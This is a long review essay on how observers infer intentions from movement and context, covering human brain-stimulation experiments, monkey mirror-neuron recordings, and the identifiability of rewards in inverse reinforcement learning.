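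After parietal pulses, the readout model predicted people's answers as well as before. People still responded to as many informative features of the movements, but they more often took a feature as evidence for the wrong intention. The readout model placed 64% of trials on the correct side without pulses, and about half of them after parietal pulses.

The encoding model was right every time, but the experiment used only 60 different reaches, and a linear model with 64 features can separate that many in almost any way. Its accuracy might well be lower for new reaches. The readout weights differed greatly between participants, with an average correlation of 0.06. People seem to use the few cues they have learned to trust, and wrist height is among the most common.

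The studies of apraxia could not test whether disrupting a supposed mirror area impairs judgements about a further goal. In this experiment, disrupting the parietal site did impair them. This result is harder to reconcile with Hickok's view that such areas only help an observer choose a response. But it does not show that people make these judgements by activating their own motor programme for drinking, because the parietal lobe could map movements to intentions in some other way.

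The evidence about the frontal cortex is mixed. Patri and colleagues stimulated the pars orbitalis, one part of the inferior frontal gyrus, and cite earlier work in which pulses over another part, the pars opercularis, did impair people's interpretation of movements. *Understanding intentions from actions*, a commentary on the roles of different brain areas, describes a related experiment by Emmanuele Tidoni and colleagues. Participants judged whether an actor was being truthful or deceptive from slight differences in the actor's movements. Pulses over the left inferior frontal gyrus made them worse at this, but pulses over the temporoparietal junction, an area researchers associate with reasoning about other minds, did not.

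### A view from across the table

Most of these clips showed little except an arm and a bottle from the side. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics Presented in Naturalistic Settings*, filmed four actors from roughly where a dinner companion would sit. The actors used four different cups and wore hats that hid their eyes, so their gaze could not reveal where they would put the cup. Participants watched each grasp once and judged whether the actor was about to drink or to move the cup.

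In the first experiment, half of the 30 participants scored 50.8% or less. The group did slightly better than chance according to a conventional statistical test, but the evidence for this was very weak in a Bayesian test. Rutkowska and colleagues therefore preregistered a larger experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data. The 49 participants with usable data averaged 46.9%, and the results were 25 times as probable under guessing as under better-than-chance performance.

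Participants scored about three standard errors below the 50% expected if the grasps had given them no information. They may have been using a cue that was misleading in these videos, much as people did after parietal stimulation. With only 32 videos of each kind, such a cue could have arisen by chance from the particular grasps the researchers filmed.

Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements, so they cannot tell whether the grasps contained too little information or people failed to extract it. They point out that the actors actually drank from the cups or moved them, so the grasps should have contained the information if kinematics are an important cue in everyday life. This is a fair challenge to Becchio's group, whose observers were close to chance when the researchers did not select which reaches to show them.

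The first experiment also recorded electrical activity from a muscle under the chin that opens the mouth. If participants simulated the actor's drinking, this muscle might have become more active as they watched the hand take a cup to drink. It did not, but its activity also showed no reliable difference when they watched the actor drink. Rutkowska and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have been too insensitive to detect simulation.

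### When the goal is harder to see

So far the movement has been almost the only evidence. Chambon and colleagues varied both movement and context in four experiments, each with 30 people. In the simplest, an actor's hand lifted, turned or moved a block, and the clip stopped before the act was complete. The context was the actor's past behaviour. At first all three acts were equally common. Later, one act appeared in 55% of the longer clips, which showed the act clearly, and the other two appeared in about 22% each. Between these clips, participants judged shorter ones in which the three acts remained equally common.

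The other experiments changed what participants had to infer. In one, the actor carried out three acts to build a shape, so the last act depended on a further goal. The remaining two involved a pair of players, and the researchers made the second more likely to match the first player's choice to cooperate or refuse, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. One required only a single act from each player, while the other again involved building something.

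The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people recognised the likelier intention than the unlikely ones.

| What people judged | Shortest clip | Middle clip | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single act | 19 | 7 | 4 |
| Act in a sequence | 24 | 16 | 5 |
| Single act, two players | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| Act in a sequence, two players | 28 | 20 | 17 |

In every row, the advantage was greatest when people saw the least of the movement. An extra 160 milliseconds of video was enough to raise accuracy for single acts from about 43% to 94% before the researchers introduced any bias. Prior expectations also had more influence when the act belonged to a sequence, as Chambon and colleagues had predicted.

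They draw a similar conclusion about social intentions, but their baseline figures weaken it. Participants already expected tit-for-tat before the researchers made it more common. On average, the likelier intention had an advantage of 18 points in the social experiments and 13 in the others, but subtracting its initial advantage leaves about 13 and 12. People did rely more on expectations in the social experiments, mostly because they already had those expectations at the start. After the same subtraction, the advantage is still clearly larger for sequences, at about 15 points, than for single acts, at about 10.

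### Movements shaped by context

Stapel and colleagues varied the scene and the constraints on the agent. In their videos, a woman took a few steps and then crawled, either under a table or beside it. A ball lay either on the floor, where she would crawl to it, or on the table, where it was irrelevant to her actions. Each video paused during her second step, and participants predicted whether she would start crawling or take another step.

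Participants were right 73% of the time when she was about to crawl under the table to the ball, but only 55% to 57% of the time in the other three situations. This looks like inverse planning from a goal and a constraint. To check, the researchers edited the same videos for two new groups, switching the ball's position between the floor and the table for one group and hiding the ball behind a black panel for the other.

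| Movement the actor made when filmed | Original scene | Ball moved | Ball hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling under the table to the ball | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| Crawling under the table with no ball to reach | 55% | 57% | 54% |

The advantage stayed with the original movement, wherever the ball appeared to be. The ball and the table had affected how the woman walked, and participants picked up on this. Stapel and colleagues did not identify the cue, but they note that people usually slow down and widen their steps several paces before an obstacle.

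Context clearly changed how much the movement revealed here. But participants knew that she would crawl eventually and only had to judge when. They could learn little from the ball's position about whether she would bend down now or a step later, but may have learned a good deal from her speed and posture. The design therefore favoured movement over context, and the experiment does not show that observers would ignore the ball if they were judging why she was crawling.

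### Context after the grasp is clear

Bianco and colleagues found that the colour of a cloth or dish still influenced people's judgements of a child's goal when the hand had completed its grasp. Earlier experiments had used longer clips to reveal more of the movement, which also gave people more time to think about the context. Bianco and colleagues avoided this by making every clip last a third of a second, whichever part of the reach it showed.

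They cite Koul's 2019 experiment on drinking and pouring for the opposing view, that people use context only when a movement is ambiguous. By their account, expectations stopped mattering in that experiment once the movement was clear enough.

Under Bayes' rule, the two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a grasp favours one goal by 20 to 1. That goal's probability is 99% if a colour also favours it by 4 to 1, and 83% if the colour favours the other goal by 4 to 1. The prior changes the probability, but the movement determines which goal is more likely. If the grasp instead favours the goal by 1,000 to 1, both probabilities exceed 99%. An experiment would then probably detect no effect of context, even if the observer still followed the same rule.

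The participants also kept relying on colour during the test, when it no longer helped because each colour, unlike in the learning phase, went with both actions equally often. This was reasonable, since nobody had told them of the change. Among the 72 participants, those who reported paying more attention to detail relied on colour somewhat more at the end of the reach, but questionnaire scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation.

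### Rock, paper, scissors

In most of these experiments, the observers watched recordings of people who had no reason to mislead anyone. Keck and colleagues instead studied 38 pairs who played rock-paper-scissors against each other. Both players swing a fist up and down before revealing their throw, so each can watch the other's arm while preparing to act. The table, room and rules stayed the same, so "context" here means only past play.

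For each player, the researchers trained a classifier on two-thirds of the session and tested it on the rest. The classifier used 11 features of wrist movement, such as peak speed, from each of three swings. Its accuracy was 47.6%, well above chance, and was the same in games the player won and games the player lost. Classifiers that used only the first swing also did better than chance, so some of the information was available early.

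Keck and colleagues compared four models of how players might use past games. The most successful was a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a player keeps a value for each throw and updates it after using it:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and α sets how fast the player learns. If rock has a value of 0.5 and α is 0.2, a win with rock raises that value to 0.6. The player is more likely to choose throws with higher values, following the same softmax rule as in inverse planning. The model describes a player who returns to whatever has been working, and it doesn't represent what the opponent intends. Playing this way may be a good way to exploit an opponent's habits without knowing what they are.

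With draws excluded, players won more often when this model gave their choice a higher probability. An increase of one standard deviation in that probability multiplied the odds of winning by 1.37, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 58%. For choices that matched the readout of the opponent's movement, the multiplier was 0.89, which would lower a 50% chance to 47%. When the learning model and the readout favored different throws, players won 60.6% of the time if they followed the model and 42.7% if they followed the readout.

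Seeing what an opponent is about to do seems unlikely to make people lose. Keck and colleagues suggest that movements in such a game are ambiguous or even deceptive, so successful players give more weight to past results. But the finding depends on how the study defines "readout".

Players never said what they expected their opponent to do, so the researchers inferred it from their choices. They assumed that a player who throws rock expects scissors, because rock beats scissors. A second classifier learned to predict this assumed expectation from the opponent's wrist. The readout score is high when the prediction agrees with the player's choice.

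Keck and colleagues sometimes describe the score more simply, as how often players choose the throw that would beat the one decoded from the opponent's movement. That calculation would by itself produce higher scores in won games than in lost ones. In won games, the player's throw beats the opponent's actual throw, so the score would equal the decoder's accuracy, about 48%. In lost games, the player's throw would beat the decoded one only when the decoder made one particular mistake, so the score would be about 26% if its mistakes were evenly divided. The reported scores were 31% to 34% in won games and about 38% in lost ones, so they must come from the second classifier.

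The second classifier's score could be linked to losing even if nobody looked at the opponent's wrist, though such a link isn't inevitable. Suppose a player throws rock half the time. The classifier learns that this player most often "expects" scissors, so it can score well on the rock games whatever the opponent's wrist does. An opponent who notices the habit will throw paper more often, and the player will lose many of those games. The score would then correlate with losing because the player was predictable.

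Another result from Keck and colleagues fits this explanation. Choosing according to a simple pattern in one's own earlier throws was associated with losing (odds ratio 0.90), which they attribute to exploitable play. Their control analyses include permutation tests, which shuffle the data to estimate how much accuracy arises by chance. These tests can show whether a score exceeds chance, but predictable habits could still make an above-chance score higher in lost games.

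A better test would hide each player's arm behind a screen until the throw. If the readout score still correlated with losing, reading the opponent's movement could not explain the correlation. Keck and colleagues propose a different test, in which people watch virtual opponents with controlled movements and say which throw they expect.

The classifier's accuracy also suggests that players could have gained from watching their opponent's wrist. A player who always chose the throw that beats the classifier's prediction would win about 64% of the games that were not draws, if the classifier's errors were split evenly between the two wrong throws. That is slightly more than players won by following the learning model in games where the two sources disagreed. No human player could do exactly this, because the classifier used the final swing and a game lasted only 1.4 seconds on average. So the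 experiment is good evidence that players do better when their choices reflect past results, but it does not show that reading an opponent's movement is a mistake.

### How reliability should set the balance

With two candidate goals, taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

log(odds after the movement) = log(odds from context) + log(likelihood ratio of the movement)

When the two terms have opposite signs, the goal favoured by the term with the larger magnitude is more likely. Context that favours drinking by 4 to 1 outweighs a grasp that favours pouring by 2 to 1, but not a grasp that favours pouring by 10 to 1. Reliability here means how strongly the information an observer can extract from a source favours one goal over another.

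By that measure, context should usually outweigh movement for ordinary grasps. Even the most readable reaches gave human observers evidence of only about 2 to 1, and the sight of a table after tea can easily be stronger evidence. Context should also outweigh movement early in a movement, when the view is poor, and when an opponent may be faking. If someone usually fakes, a movement that looks like preparation for one act is evidence for another.

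Observers should give movement more weight than context when the context suits several goals about equally well, or when the hand has begun to do something that only one of those goals requires. Movement also deserves more weight when the observer knows the person's habits or has long practice at the activity, because such an observer can learn more from it. A machine with motion-capture cameras might reasonably rely on movement where a person across the table should rely on context.

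All this assumes that observers know how reliable context and movement are. In the experiments by Chambon and Bianco, people learned that one goal was more likely and kept expecting it in test clips where it no longer was. They had little chance to correct this because the test clips were too short or came without feedback. Outside the laboratory, people often see how an action ends and can learn whether the context or the movement was the better guide.

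## New recordings of what mirror neurons represent, 2010 to 2026

Experiments on people can measure how much they rely on movement and context, but not what individual neurons represent, so researchers went back to monkeys. Fogassi's 2005 experiment had found parietal neurons that distinguished grasping to eat from grasping to place, but the monkey could also tell from a container which action was coming. It was unclear whether premotor neurons made the same distinction, and whether either kind of neuron responded to the goal itself.

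### Eating and placing in two brain areas

In *Ventral Premotor and Inferior Parietal Cortices Make Distinct Contribution to Action Organization*, Bonini, Rozzi and colleagues (2010) recorded from premotor area F5 and the inferior parietal lobule in the same two monkeys. The monkeys grasped food to eat it or to place it in a container, and watched an experimenter do the same. The food lay in a narrow groove, which forced the monkeys to use the same grip for both actions.

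| Neurons | Fired more for eating | Fired more for placing | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5, monkey grasps (139) | 23% | 15% | 62% |
| Parietal, monkey grasps (120) | 43% | 12% | 45% |
| F5 mirror neurons, monkey watches (35) | 60% | 6% | 34% |
| Parietal mirror neurons, monkey watches (28) | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The further goal affected more neurons in the parietal lobe than in F5 when the monkeys acted, but the two areas hardly differed when the monkeys watched. Bonini and colleagues tested 23 of the F5 mirror neurons in both situations. Nine preferred the same action in both, seven had no preference in either, and seven had one in only one situation.

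Bonini and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the monkey understand why someone is grasping. But their experiment leaves open the same two alternatives as Fogassi's, because the container was again present only for placing and the article gives no measurements of the experimenter's reaches.

Another doubt is that some neurons may have been responding to the start of the next movement. The researchers counted firing as part of the grasp until 300 milliseconds after the hand touched the target, and by then the hand had begun to carry it away. Of the neurons with a preference when the monkey acted, 58% in F5 and 74% in the parietal lobe showed it only after contact.

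In *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, Kilner and Lemon average these parietal results with Fogassi's and find that 53% of mirror neurons fired more when the monkey watched eating, 17% fired more when it watched placing, and 30% showed no difference. They also warn that a neuron can respond even if its response fails a statistical test. This warning applies to the 30%, because Bonini's group recorded only about ten trials of each action.

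### Viewpoint and value

Kilner and Lemon also review evidence that mirror neurons can respond differently to the same act. In one experiment, researchers showed monkeys an act from three viewpoints, and 149 of 201 F5 mirror neurons preferred some viewpoints to others, including 60 that preferred just one. In another experiment, 40 of 87 neurons fired more when the experimenter grasped an object associated with a reward, and 11 fired more when the object brought no reward.

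They conclude that what the monkey sees cannot fully explain the firing, and that other brain areas must also influence these neurons, as predictive coding requires. The effect of reward supports this conclusion. The effect of viewpoint supports it less strongly, because changing the viewpoint also changes the image, so a purely visual neuron could show the same effect. The viewpoint effect also counts against a pure goal code, since someone reaching for food has the same goal whether the monkey sees them from the front or the side.

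Reward could also help explain why so many neurons preferred eating. Bonini and colleagues reply that the monkeys received no reward for watching and saw the actions in an unpredictable order. The monkeys were therefore probably not expecting food themselves, but food might still seem more valuable to them when someone is about to eat it. The neurons that preferred placing are harder to explain this way.

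### Reading many neurons together

More recent studies use population decoding, which measures the information in a group of neurons. Suppose neuron A fires 30 times a second when a monkey lifts an object and 10 times when it twists one, while neuron B does the reverse. A classifier, called a decoder, learns the firing pattern for each action and then assigns each new trial to the action whose pattern it most resembles. With many neurons, the decoder can be accurate even if each neuron is unreliable.

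Researchers can also train the decoder on trials in which the monkey acts and test it on trials in which the monkey watches. Suppose neurons A and B swapped preferences whenever the monkey watched. A decoder trained on watching trials would still identify every observed act, but one trained on acting trials would misidentify all of them. The neurons would carry information about both executed and observed acts, but in different codes.

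As with movements, this measures encoding and not readout, so the rest of the brain may not use the information.

### Lifting, twisting and shifting

Under direct matching, seeing someone lift an object should activate F5 in much the same way as lifting it oneself. Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails*, using three identical-looking objects. The actor had to lift one, twist another and shift the third sideways, and a coloured light showed which act to perform. The monkeys performed these acts in one set of trials and watched a person perform them in another.

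The acts differed in their immediate goal (the position in which the actor had to hold the object) and in their kinematics, including the grip. The researchers kept the reward the same, so they did not vary the further goal.

They analysed 177 mirror neurons in F5 over 12 periods of each act, which gave 2,124 combinations of neuron and period. In 458 of these, firing differed between the observed acts. The researchers then used three tests to find out how often the code was the same when the monkey acted:

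| Test of a shared code | Share of the 458 that passed | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Each act produced the same firing rate in both situations | 6% | No |
| The same act produced the highest, or the lowest, rate in both | 18% | Yes |
| A decoder trained on acting could identify observed acts | 14% | Yes |

About a fifth of the neurons used the same code for acting and watching at some point, but nearly all of these used different codes at other times. When a decoder was trained on the whole population's activity during watching, it identified every observed act when the object reached its final position. A decoder trained on activity during acting was right at most 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

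The neurons therefore carried much information about what the monkey saw, mostly in a different code from the one they used when the monkey acted. Pomper and colleagues conclude that F5 mirror neurons as a whole do not represent an observed action as if the observer were performing it.

This is strong evidence against a literal version of direct matching, but it does not rule out a goal code. The monkey faced the person, so an object that the person shifted to their right moved to the monkey's left. Neurons that represented the object's final position from the monkey's viewpoint would use different codes for acting and watching, yet still represent the immediate goal.

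Some mirror neurons fire more when a monkey performs an action but less when it watches the same action. In *Corticospinal mirror neurons*, Kraskov, Philipp and colleagues (2014) identified 25 mirror neurons in F5 that send signals from the cortex towards the spinal cord. All 25 fired more when the monkey grasped food. When the monkey watched someone else grasp it, 11 fired more and 14 fired less. Kraskov and colleagues suggest that the mirror system helps to prevent unwanted movements while the animal watches.

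Pomper and colleagues propose that mirror neurons track progress through the steps towards a goal, such as touching the object and then moving it into position. This might help an observer notice when something goes wrong. They cite an experiment in which damage to certain F5 neurons made monkeys worse at detecting another individual's wrong choices. Hickok had complained that nobody had shown such an effect of damage to F5, but noticing a wrong choice is different from working out what someone intends.

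It is also unclear whose goal the neurons track, because the observing monkey wants the act to succeed too. Pomper and colleagues suggest varying the actor's reward while keeping the observer's the same. The neurons' firing should reflect the reward the actor expects if they track the actor's pursuit of the goal, but not if they track the observer's own.

### Four objects and four grips

Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 neurons in the premotor cortex of two monkeys. Of these, 285 were mirror neurons, 240 of which had enough trials to analyse. The monkeys grasped four objects and watched a person grasp them. Each object had its own grip: the whole hand for a large sphere, the fingers without the thumb for a cylinder, a hooked index finger for a ring, and finger and thumb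 for a small cube.

A decoder could identify the grip from the moment the object appeared when the monkey was about to act, but only after the person began to move when the monkey was watching. During watching, the decoder was most accurate near the end of the reach. Yet the monkey could have predicted the grip before the person moved, because the object was already there and the person performed the grasps in blocks.

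Under both action reconstruction and predictive coding, the motor system can prepare for an expected movement, but decoding showed no sign of a predicted grip. The monkeys may have had no reason to predict the grip, since they received the same reward after every trial.

The researchers ranked the four grips by how strongly each neuron fired, once for acting and once for watching. The two rankings were similar enough to count as congruent in only 67 of the 240 neurons (28%). A decoder trained on acting could identify observed grips from about the middle of the movement, and one trained on watching could identify performed grips, but both depended entirely on the congruent neurons.

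The researchers then gave the neurons different weights for acting and watching, chosen to make the two sets of patterns as similar as possible. Decoding now worked for most of the movement and was better than chance even with neurons that were not congruent. Chatzimichail and colleagues conclude that matching is a matter of degree and arises in populations of neurons.

The results of Chatzimichail's group and Pomper's group conflict less than they may seem to. Both found partial overlap, but Chatzimichail's group also looked for a way to translate one code into the other. A brain area that used such a translation would need to weight the neurons differently depending on whether the monkey was acting or watching. Direct matching was attractive because it seemed to need no translation.

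### Grip, movement and goal

Chatzimichail and colleagues also tracked the thumb, index finger and wrist. A weighted sum of neural activity predicted the hand's position, speed and grip opening during both executed and observed grasps. Hand measurements from just 200 milliseconds early in the reach predicted neural patterns that distinguished the four grips.

But they recorded hand movements and neurons in separate sessions, so they could compare only the averages for each grip. Average firing could be related to average movement even if the neurons only identified the grip and changed their activity at the right times. To show that neurons follow the movement itself, researchers would need to record both at once and test whether firing varies with small differences between grasps of the same type.

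The relationship also differed between acting and watching. A formula fitted to observed movements could predict the monkey's own movements, at least well enough to distinguish the grips, but a formula fitted to the monkey's own movements failed to predict the observed ones. The second kind of prediction matters most for direct matching, according to which observers interpret what they see with the code they use to act.

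The mirror neurons' activity distinguished the four grips, which challenges the idea that these neurons represent only the goal of getting hold of something. But each grip went with a different object, so the neurons could have been responding partly to the object. Taking the ring and taking the cube could also count as different immediate goals.

Chatzimichail and colleagues acknowledge that grip and object varied together. They reply that, in their earlier analysis, kinematics explained much more of the activity during observation than the objects' features did. The object was also present before the reach, when the decoder could not yet identify the grip, which is evidence against a response to the object alone. The neurons might still respond to the object, but only once a hand approaches it.

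The study does not test intention, because nobody grasped the same object for different further goals. Chatzimichail and colleagues suggest that some apparent preferences for a goal may be sensitivity to movement, since people reach differently depending on their intentions. That could explain some of the preferences for eating or placing, but testing it would require measuring the experimenter's reaches in those tasks.

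### What counts as understanding

In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur review a decade of research, including brain imaging, brain stimulation and patient studies. They conclude that brain areas with mirror neurons help people to distinguish observed acts, such as different grips, but not to infer intentions. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Motor Mindreading?*, they say these areas represent, for example, opening a particular bottle rather than the more abstract goal "to open".

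Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, objected that researchers used "action understanding" to mean perceiving an action, identifying its goal, or working out the actor's intention. Evidence that mirror neurons help with one of these abilities is not evidence that they help with the others.

The strongest human evidence against Heyes and Catmur's conclusion is the experiment by Patri and colleagues, in which magnetic pulses over the parietal lobe impaired judgements about whether a hand was reaching to drink or to pour. But participants could judge only from the movement, so the pulses might have disrupted their interpretation of it without affecting any later step that combines that interpretation with context.

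In *Mirror neurons 30 years later* (2022), Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, including Gallese, defend a larger role for the motor system. They cite Patri's experiment and one in which researchers applied pulses to the premotor cortex. Pulses over the hand area made people worse at recognising mimed hand actions, and pulses over the lip area made them worse at recognising mimed mouth actions. This is good evidence that the motor system contributes to recognising acts, but Heyes and Catmur already accept such a contribution.

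Defenders such as Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues have also given up the simplest form of direct matching, and accept that the mirror mechanism does more than match each observed action to the observer's own plan for it. They think the similarity between neural activity during acting and watching comes mostly from populations of neurons, and that context can activate these neurons before a movement, or even when an expected movement never happens. They cite evidence for two responses in the human motor system, an early and fairly unspecific one about 150 milliseconds after an observed action begins, and a more flexible one at about 300 milliseconds. Disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex alters the later response.

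They also suggest that seeing an action prepares the observer to respond, much as seeing a cup prepares someone to grasp it. This is close to Hickok's proposal that mirror neurons link what an animal sees to useful actions. Pomper and colleagues doubt that it explains their own results, because their monkeys had no opportunity to respond to what they saw.

### How to test for a goal code

To test whether mirror neurons represent a further goal, researchers need to vary the movement and the context separately. They could film someone grasping the same piece of food with the same grip, sometimes to eat it and sometimes to place it in a container that is always present. Motion capture would measure each reach, and a coloured light could indicate what the person was about to do.

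Video would let the researchers show exactly the same reach with either colour. Fewer F5 neurons respond to videos than to live actions (22% compared with 46% in one study that Kilner and Lemon review), but those that do respond fire about as strongly. The researchers could also swap the colours' meanings partway through and let the monkey learn the new rule. The table shows what each explanation predicts for firing during the grasp.

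| What the monkey sees | Neuron responds to movement | Neuron responds to the light itself | Neuron represents the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reach, different colours | No difference | Difference | Difference |
| Same reach, after the colours swap meanings | No difference | Preference stays with the colour | Preference moves with the meaning |
| No light, reaches typical of eating or placing | Difference | No difference | Difference, if the monkey can tell the reaches apart |

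The most informative test would be to train a decoder on trials in which only the light indicates the goal, then test it on trials in which only the movement does. If the decoder succeeded, the neurons would be representing something common to both sources, as they must if they encode the goal. If it failed even though the monkey could use both sources, the neurons would be carrying separate information about the light and the movement.

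Even if a decoder could read the goal from these neurons, that would not show whether they infer it or receive it from elsewhere in the brain. The researchers could train the monkey to look at the person's mouth or the container, depending on where it expects the food to go, and then briefly silence the neurons. If the monkey still looked at the correct place, the monkey would not need those neurons to infer the goal.

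## Why behaviour alone cannot fix an agent's reward, 2000 to 2026

Two goals can lead to exactly the same behaviour, in which case an observer cannot tell them apart by watching for longer. Computer scientists have worked out when this happens and what an observer can do about it, mostly in the field of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and a machine learns the policy (the choice of action in each state) that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Inverse planning is similar but usually considers a short list of goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning treats any reward function as a candidate.

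Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave well in a particular domain. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these uses have different requirements. If the aim is only to have a machine copy a skill, any reward function that helps it do so is good enough, but finding out what someone wants requires the right one.

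Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, are mostly concerned with the harder task. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue that an autonomous system must align its values with those of the people around it to be helpful and safe. Since people struggle to write down everything they want, a system might learn it from what they do. But if it infers the wrong reward, it could predict people perfectly in familiar situations and still work against them in new ones.

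### One door, several rewards

Suppose an agent can leave its desk by a left or a right door. The left door opens onto a corridor with a coffee machine and, beyond it, the building's exit. The right door opens onto an empty room. The agent always takes the left door. It may want coffee, want to go home, or just like that door.

It may also want nothing at all. Ng and Russell showed that a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

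(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and P_a contains the same probabilities if the agent takes action a instead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition means that no single change of action would lead, on average, to better states. If R is zero everywhere, every action is equally good, so the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy.

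In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) say that no experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because an indifferent agent might do anything. Nor can an experiment reveal whether every reward has been multiplied by a positive number, as when counting in cents instead of dollars, or had the same constant added to it. They call these cases representational unidentifiability. Experimental unidentifiability, the more serious problem, occurs when the observed behaviour fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, such as a reward for coffee and a reward for leaving.

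Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't show that the chosen reward is the agent's actual one. In the office example, the left door wins by the same margin whether the agent gets a reward of 2 for coffee or 2 for leaving, so the rule cannot choose between them.

Another source of ambiguity is reward shaping, which programmers use to help machines learn faster by giving them extra rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that one kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as follows, for a move from state s to state s′:

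new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so the extra rewards from states along the way cancel, and every route from the agent's desk changes its total reward by the same amount.

Suppose the true reward is 2 for coffee, with no discounting, and the corridor has a potential of 2 while everything else has a potential of 0. The agent now earns 2 for entering the corridor. When it takes the coffee and leaves, it earns 2 for the coffee and loses 2 for leaving, for a total of 0. The reward now comes from entering the corridor instead of taking the coffee, but the agent behaves as before.

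Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains when agents follow the softmax rule used in inverse planning. Every reward that fits such an agent's policy has the form

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

where λ sets how random the agent's choices are and v, the value of each state, can be anything. In a grid with 100 squares and five actions, the reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent ones, because the probabilities of the five actions in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each square.

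*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that behaviour alone cannot determine an agent's reward because of the problem itself, not because of a weakness in any method. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions. It adds that behaviour also does not determine the reward for anything the agent never does.

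Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that a machine which only has to find the best policy can use any reward that leads to that policy. Shaping as defined above doesn't change which policy is best, even if the environment changes. If someone moves the coffee to the empty room, the shaped reward still gives the agent 2 for entering the corridor, but takes the 2 away when it leaves without coffee, so going right is still best. But an observer who has only seen the old layout might summarise the reward as "2 for the left door, 0 for coffee". That summary fits everything the agent has done so far, but the observer would use it to predict the wrong door once the coffee moves.

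### Moving the coffee

If the agent always chooses what is best for it, moving the coffee to the room on the right shows which side it prefers. If it goes right, it values the coffee at least as much as everything on the left, though it might still value the exit somewhat.

A softmax agent reveals more, because how often it chooses each door depends on how much better one door is than the other. The table shows how often such an agent takes the left door when the rationality parameter β is 1.

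| What the agent values | Coffee and exit both left | Coffee moved right | Only exit moved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, worth 2 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Exit, worth 2 | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Coffee and exit, worth 1 each | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| The left door itself, worth 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

In the original layout, all four agents behave identically, so no amount of observation there would distinguish them. Moving the coffee identifies the agent that wants only coffee, but an agent that wants to leave still behaves like one that likes the left door. The observer must also move the exit to tell those two apart.

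The observer can also work out the size of each reward from the percentages. With β at 1, the logarithm of the odds of going left equals the total reward on the left minus the total on the right. Suppose an agent goes left 88% of the time in the original layout, 73% after the coffee moves and 50% when only the exit has moved. The logarithms are 2, 1 and 0. Moving the coffee takes its value from the left and adds it to the right, so the difference between the totals falls by twice that value. The difference fell by 1, so the coffee is worth 0.5. By the same reasoning the exit is worth 1, which leaves 0.5 for the door. Without knowing β, the observer could work out only the proportions, 1 to 2 to 1.

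### How many environments are enough

Amin and Singh asked what an experimenter could learn by choosing the agent's environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest route to square x. Square y lies on some of those routes, so y might be worthless or might hold a smaller reward that the agent collects on the way. The experimenter can find out which by adding walls. In one layout, the agent chooses y when reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most four.

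They then imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter first finds the best state by making the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which shows how much the state is worth. Because one environment can test many states at once, about 27 experiments would be enough to value 1,000 states to within 1% of the range from worst to best.

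The result depends on strong conditions. The reward must depend only on the state, the agent must behave optimally in every new environment, and it must not be indifferent to everything. Even then, the experimenter learns the reward only up to its scale and an added constant. Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings, and they also study an experimenter who can only move walls in a ten-by-ten grid. The best square was worth 10, five others were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. With a single layout, the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

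Cao and colleagues need only two environments to recover the reward up to a constant, but they assume a softmax agent. The observer must know the agent's full policy in both environments, how its actions change the state, how strongly it discounts the future and how random its choices are. The reward must be the same in both environments, and the environments must differ enough. Two discount factors can replace two environments, because an agent that cares less about the future shows more clearly what it wants now.

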